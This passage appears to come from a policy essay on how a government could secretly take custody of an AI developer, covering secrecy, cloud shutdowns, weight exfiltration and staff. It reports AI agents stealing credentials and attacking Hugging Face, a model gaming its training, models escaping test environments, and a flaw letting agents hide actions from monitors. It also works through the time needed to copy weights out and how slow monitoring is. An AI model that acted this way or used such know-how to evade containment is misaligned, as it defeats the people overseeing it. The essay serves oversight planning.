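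The Medicare case gives some idea of how long officials can keep a secret like this. The news spread over about two weeks from one agency to the intelligence services, several ministers and the prime minister's office, and Albanese still announced it himself. But his government needed OpenAI to keep quiet. Ministerial staff worried that the company would publish first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask it not to publish without agreement. A government can't make that request of a company it is secretly preparing to take over.

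### Who might notice

Employees could notice a takeover being prepared even if nobody told them. Engineers at a data centre might wonder why officials wanted a map of one customer's machines. If the government covertly probed the developer's network, the probing would look like an attack, which the company's security staff are employed to detect. Journalists also follow the leading developers more closely than they follow a local bank.

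AI systems could leak the takeover plan, a risk no bank regulator has had to plan for. Many companies let AI assistants read email and internal messages, and an assistant might include a message about the plan in a manager's routine morning summary. Officials could also expose the plan if they used the developer's own product to draft the takeover documents, which would put the plan on the developer's servers.

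A system that was looking for information would be harder to guard against. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board where they exchanged information, and some 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI reported no sign that they were watching for a shutdown. But similar skills would let a system read its owners' plans.

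If a developer were taken over because it had lost control of a model, the planners would have to assume that the model could read anything on the company's network. They would need to meet in person or use separate computers. This would slow them down and make it harder to bring in the company's engineers, who do most of their work on that network.

### Why managers might resist

A bank's managers have little to gain by resisting, because the regulator can close the bank anyway and its shares are usually almost worthless by then. Managers who hide records also risk prison and the end of their careers in banking.

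The managers of an AI developer could have much more to lose than those of a failing bank, because their company might be solvent, growing and extremely valuable. They might believe in good faith that the government had misunderstood the evidence, or that it wanted the model for itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would make the second suspicion easier to believe. They might also fear that a careless competitor would take the lead while officials ran their company.

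With a few days' warning, a company could lawfully ask a court to block the takeover, tell the public its side of the story, and ask its customers and employees for support. In 1952, the steel companies reached a judge on the night the government seized their mills, and a company with advance notice could have its court papers ready.

A company determined to resist could also copy its model weights, send them abroad, remove records or change who had access to its systems. The FDIC faces a similar danger when it warns the managers of a fraudulent bank, as the buried documents at Keystone showed. If a banker secretly moves a loan portfolio, someone will eventually notice it is missing, but copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the new managers might never know that another copy existed.

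If news of a planned takeover leaked, the public's reaction would probably do less damage than it does at a bank, because customers could stop using a developer's models but couldn't withdraw its computers or weights. The danger would depend mostly on what the developer's managers did with the news.

### The case for expecting consent

The remaining possibility is that the managers would agree. A government deals with only a handful of leading AI developers and already talks to them often. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Albanese by phone about the Medicare incident and admitted that the company's protocols had fallen short. Anthropic itself switched off Fable 5 when the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June.

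The companies have also publicly asked for tighter control. In September, heads of leading AI firms urged the United Nations to regulate their technology. OpenAI wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. After the July attack, OpenAI wrote that it might have to pace its models' capabilities to keep its safeguards ahead of them. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, so executives who resisted might face opposition from their own staff.

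If this is a good guide to their behaviour, the government could begin as the FDIC does, with a call to the chief executive. The company would supply the plans of its systems and the names of the people who run them. Officials would still want to keep the takeover secret from thieves and hostile governments, but they would not need to surprise the company.

The evidence that AI developers would consent to a takeover is weaker than the evidence that they would consent to regulation. A rule that slows every developer leaves each company under its own managers and may protect it from competitors, while a receiver would remove those managers. Even on regulation, the record is mixed. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy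 Regulation* reports that AI executives met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

Whether managers would consent also depends on why the government is acting. If they had lost control of a model, they would probably welcome help, and the planners would mainly have to keep their messages away from the model. They would be much less likely to consent if they disputed that there was any danger, which is also when a government would have the most reason to replace them. Executives' general goodwill is therefore weak evidence that they would consent when a takeover would matter most.

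A government could reduce its need for secrecy by learning about every developer before any of them was in trouble. Wasil and colleagues suggested permanent on-site inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, and regular interviews with employees. California's idea of on-site verifiers is similar. Inspectors would already know the systems and the staff, so officials would have fewer questions to ask that might arouse suspicion in the last few days before a takeover. Routine visits would also provide some cover, as compulsory resolution plans do for large banks. The cover would be limited, though, because there are so few developers that even a small change in the inspectors' routine at one would probably attract attention.

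## Taking control of an AI developer's computers, models and staff

A legal order would give a government the right to command an AI developer, but someone would still have to switch off machines, guard model weights and deal with customers. How much of this is necessary depends on the government's aim. Officials might only want the developer to stop training and using its models, or they might also want to prevent anyone from copying the models. Or they might want to run the company under new management, as the FDIC does with a bank.

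The FDIC has to keep a bank's services going, or at least pay insured depositors within days. A custodian (an official who takes charge of an AI developer for a limited purpose) might have an easier job. A custodian who only wanted to stop the work could leave bills unpaid and most of the systems unexplored.

Any account of the first weekend of a takeover is partly guesswork, because the evidence comes from bank closures, ordinary computing practice and the occasions in 2026 when developers stopped their own systems.

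| Task | Who can do it | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Take over accounts and passwords | The developer's system administrators | Cloud companies can reset rented accounts, but the developer's own systems may stay locked for days |
| Shut down the developer's own data centres | Site operators | Federal agents can enter and cut the power |
| Shut down rented computers | The cloud company | Agents must find the right machines in a building that other customers share |
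| Secure model weights and backups | Security and storage engineers | The custodian may never find every copy |
| Keep essential customers supplied | Operations staff and cloud companies | Customers must switch to another model |
| Explain how the systems work | The engineers who built them | Nobody can make them stay |

### Who operates the computers

Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent these chips from cloud companies because building a data centre costs so much. Other developers run their own sites or work closely with one provider.

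Google and Meta have their own data centres, and xAI built its main site in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI has long rented computers from Microsoft, and in 2025 it also began using a large site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs the machines. Anthropic rents from Google and from Amazon, which opened a very large site for it in Indiana in 2025. Anthropic then announced plans for custom-built data centres in Texas and New York. Most of the biggest sites are in the United States, but OpenAI has also announced projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

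An AI developer's computing arrangements change every few months, so a custodian would need a recent list of its sites, showing where each one is and who can shut it down. A developer that rents all its computers depends on outside companies that can switch them off. Google, by contrast, is a developer, a cloud company and a landlord at once, so no independent company could carry out an order against its AI laboratory.

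### Stopping training and use

If the developer rents its computers, the simplest approach is to go to the cloud company, which can suspend the developer's account without knowing its passwords or understanding its work. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies enforce AI rules in this way, protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much computing power, and verify what developers tell regulators.

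A cloud company could also confirm that the work had stopped. According to Heim and colleagues, billing and technical data that these companies already have would probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work has used. The same records would not show what the developer had trained a model on or which safety tests it had run, but a custodian checking on Saturday morning that the chips are idle doesn't need those details.

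In June 2026 cloud companies helped withdraw two models within hours. The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off access to them for all its customers too. The State of AI, a news site, reports that sessions already under way failed and that the models also became unavailable on Microsoft's services.

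Those companies were acting on the developer's request, but they would probably also obey a lawful order that the developer opposed, since a cloud company has many other customers and little reason to risk prosecution for one of them. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computers and owns shares in it, yet the June warning to officials about Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

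If a cloud company did refuse, officials would have to either cut the power to a whole building, which would take unrelated businesses offline, or search it for the developer's machines without the only map of where they are.

A developer's own data centre is simpler in that respect, because agents can cut its power by hand, without passwords, if the operators won't shut it down. This method is crude, and it involves more than disconnecting the site from the grid. Large data centres also have batteries and generators, which someone has to turn off.

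Cutting the power also does little permanent damage to a training run. Developers regularly save the half-trained model as a checkpoint, and a run that loses power can restart from the last one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed a model called Mythos Preview gaming its training, discarded three days of work and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Because a stop is so easy to reverse, a judge might accept it more readily than a sale or a takeover, but it lasts only as long as someone keeps the power from being switched back on.

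Cutting the power also gets around an administrator who won't cooperate. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's main network. The police arrested him, but the city was locked out for 12 days, until he gave the passwords to the mayor in jail. Fortunately for the city, the network kept working the whole time. With a dangerous AI system, the custodian's aim would be to prevent it from running for 12 days while nobody could change its settings.

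Switching off the computers should also halt agents that have broken into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. An agent normally needs the developer's chips for every step it takes, even inside another company's systems. However, ordinary programs the agent has left running elsewhere could survive the shutdown, as could a copy of the model on someone else's machines. The custodian would therefore need a list of the outside systems the agents had reached, which could be long. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

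### Customers who lose the service

Stopping a model also harms its users. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. They could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. If a custodian shut down the whole company, those models would be unavailable too.

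*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers arrange alternatives for their customers before an emergency. It also describes measures milder than a shutdown, such as blocking certain users, limiting how many requests each customer can make, disabling some features or banning risky uses. In one of its scenarios, a developer limits requests for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies.

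This would be harder for an outsider. The milder measures require staff who can operate the developer's filters and customer database. Without their help, a custodian might have to choose between a full shutdown and no action. The list of essential customers may also not exist. If a hospital's scheduling software reaches a model through a cloud company, for example, the developer would see only the cloud company's traffic.

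Exemptions also make sense only for some dangers, such as criminals misusing a model, when the custodian can keep it running for an ambulance service. They don't make sense if the developer has lost control of the model itself, because each exempt customer is a reason to leave it switched on.

### Keeping copies from leaving

To contain a model, the custodian has to be quicker than someone copying a file. The time needed to send the weights over a network is roughly:

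time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ speed of the link in bits per second

Suppose the model is made up of 2 trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a link that carries 10 gigabits per second can send it in about 27 minutes. If the custodian served the order at 6 p.m. and an employee began copying at once, the copy would be complete before 6:30.

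If nobody noticed the transfer, a connection of about 71 megabits per second could send the whole file in the 63 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. Many homes have faster connections. The file would also fit on a portable drive.

The FDIC can take custody of a bank's records after it is appointed receiver, because most fraudulent transfers that evening would need another bank's help. To secure an AI model, the custodian would have to block outgoing connections before telling the managers. A cloud company could do this for rented machines, but at a developer's own site, the people who control the connections usually work for the developer.

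### Why nothing is missing afterwards

A bank deposit is an entry in a ledger. If a customer moves $1 million to another bank, the first bank owes the customer $1 million less, the second owes $1 million more, and the payment system records the transfer. Falsifying one set of books creates a mismatch with another, and the FDIC's accountants rely on this when they check balances with outsiders.

Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, and the developer can still run it as usual. A copy might exist in another country, and it would not appear in any other institution's accounts.

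Any evidence is in the logs that record who opened the file and how much data left the network. Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. A server reads the weights whenever it loads the model, so the storage system may record thousands of legitimate reads in a week. The log shows that an account read the file, but may not show what happened to the data next. The people or AI agents whose conduct is in question could also alter a log on the developer's own machines, so a cloud company's separate record would be more trustworthy.

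Access limits make the logs more useful. An unexplained read of the weights is easier to trace if 20 people and programs have access than if 2,000 do, because investigators can check all 20. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to the systems that hold its weights, meaning access they don't have to request each time. It does not say how many accounts remain. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless specifically permitted.

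Capping the speed of outgoing data would help too. If the storage system let no more than 10 megabits per second out of the building, copying out the 2-terabyte file would take about 18 and a half days, so a custodian who arrived on the first weekend would have time to interrupt it. The cap would not stop someone with access to the machines from copying the file to a drive. It would also have to allow for the developer's own deliveries of new models to other data centres.

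A stolen copy of encrypted model weights is useless without the key, so a custodian who controlled the keys could worry less about stray backups. But the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, and the engineers who manage the keys would be among the first people the custodian had to win over.

Monitoring alone is too slow for this task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have up to another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. In an hour, someone could send the example model over the 10-gigabit link twice.

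The custodian would also have to find every legitimate copy of the finished model, its checkpoints and its backups, including the copies at each site that serves customers. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so its models run on several companies' machines. O'Brien and colleagues warn developers to be careful about partners who have access to the weights, because a developer can withdraw a model only while it still controls it.

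This work took Anthropic much longer than a weekend, even with its own staff. From early April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. A custodian would have far fewer people and less knowledge, so the realistic aim for a first weekend would be to preserve whatever limits and logs the developer already had.

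### Running the company

To keep an AI developer in business, the custodian would have to do nearly everything the FDIC does at a bank, and would need more help from the staff than the FDIC does. It would need working accounts on the main systems. Changing the administrators' passwords might not be enough, because programs have their own credentials and people already logged in may stay logged in. Changing every credential at once could also break services that depend on the old ones.

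The custodian would have to keep paying the cloud companies, which might otherwise suspend the machines, and assure them that the new management had the authority to give orders. It would also need staff on duty to repair faults and block misuse. A bank's computers can do much the same work on Monday as they did on Friday, but an AI service's staff would have to keep updating its safeguards because people constantly look for new ways around them.

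The FDIC keeps a failed bank's employees by offering them pay and the prospect of a job with the buyer. AI engineers have better alternatives, and competitors could start recruiting them on Saturday. Many also own shares in their company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. SVB's staff were offered one and a half times their salary, but that would mean little to an engineer whose shares had just lost most of their value.

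Legal control of an AI developer can quickly become worthless without its staff, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. On Friday 17 November the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal power to do. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Late on the following Tuesday, the board agreed to bring Altman back. The employees were defending a popular boss against a board that had barely explained itself, so they might behave differently in a real emergency. But if a government couldn't reveal its evidence, its actions would seem similarly unexplained to staff.

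The government could also lose engineers through its own rules. The June export-control order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. If a custodian applied the same restriction during a takeover, some of the people who understood the systems best might be unable to work on them.

A custodian who only wanted to stop the work could send the staff home on full pay. One who wanted to contain the model weights would need a few of them, mainly the engineers who control storage, networks and keys. One who wanted to keep the company running would need most of them, and a court is unlikely to order engineers to keep working there if they want to leave.

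### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Most of the training involved was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards.

| Developer | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and product work | Two weeks |
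| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills, and briefly its own | Use of its released models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Presumably lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some |
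| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Presumably services for customers | 11 days |

OpenAI says it also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet-connected tools immediately after the Hugging Face incident. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some runs could resume as soon as they met the new rules, while others needed changes first. OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August without giving its exact dates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), work on products continued, so customers would hardly have noticed.

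OpenAI kept Astra, a model it had not yet released, partly on hold for longer because it thought the model might be dangerously good at hacking. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

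Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. During the pauses, it installed software that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of the riskier tasks were waiting for staff to review them by hand.

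OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

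The pauses took days or weeks because the companies were repairing their systems. The shutdowns themselves seem to have been quick, though neither company has published a minute-by-minute record. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can be timed more precisely. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by 12:25 a.m. Kahn was reporting that the company had disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic therefore took about seven hours at most to disable models that it described as available to hundreds of millions of people.

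Reversing it took longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored its own services the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could promise only that access through the three cloud companies would follow as quickly as possible.

### From willing developers to unwilling ones

The pauses are good evidence that developers have the technical means to stop large amounts of work quickly, but much weaker evidence that work could be stopped as quickly at a developer that didn't want to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which work to stop, their engineers knew which runs were risky, and both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

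An outsider would have trouble checking any of this. A reluctant company could pause the run officials had heard about and continue similar work under another name. After the September pause, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A custodian who relied on the developer's own monitoring would also miss any activity that such flaws concealed.

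The June case is more useful because Anthropic disagreed with the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. But a person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Either way, the company complied that evening while publicly arguing that the government was wrong. This suggests that a law-abiding developer will stop even when it objects. But the order left the managers in charge of the company and in control of the weights, so they gave up far less by obeying than they would in a takeover.

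A company's promises are also an uncertain guide to what it will do. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models outgrew its safeguards, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, as Axios notes. It still paused some of its work that summer. It could also have left the commitment unchanged and found reasons not to apply it.

### How far concentration helps

Officials might be able to stop training quickly because advanced models can be trained in only a small number of places. A developer can't move tens of thousands of chips over a weekend, and it would struggle to rent as many elsewhere without anyone noticing. If officials can reach the cloud companies and the owners of the largest sites, they can stop most of the training without help from the developer's staff.

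This argument is strong for training a model but weaker for running one. The 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each, and two ordinary AI servers with eight such chips apiece would leave about a terabyte free for processing tasks. Someone with a stolen copy could therefore run it in a small office, though only for a limited number of tasks at a time. Concentration offers real protection against thousands of agents working at once, as in the July attack, but little against one criminal group using the model as an expert hacker.

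Even shutting down a developer's models is harder when some of the computers are abroad. The developer's American staff, or an American cloud company, could normally shut down rented machines abroad remotely. If they refused, US agents would have no right to enter the building and would need the host government's police. That government might not want to help. After Fable 5 disappeared, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. A country that had paid for a data centre to avoid being cut off might keep it running. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through cloud companies needs several countries to take part, since developers could otherwise move work to places with looser rules.

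A government with the cloud companies' help could probably stop most of a leading developer's work within a day, even if the managers objected. A company that owned its data centres, had sites abroad and was willing to break the law would be the hardest to stop. If someone had copied the model's weights before the order arrived, the government could not contain the model, though stopping the developer's work would still be worthwhile. Wasil and colleagues recommend securing the weights before a model becomes dangerous, because a leak could badly weaken the government's response.

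They also want the government to hold regular emergency drills. To test a takeover, a drill could give an outside team one weekend to stop a training run and locate every copy of one model, without help from the developer's managers. OpenAI's September tests were a partial step toward such a drill, since its agents tried to break out of the company's systems. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported testing whether outsiders could take control of those systems.
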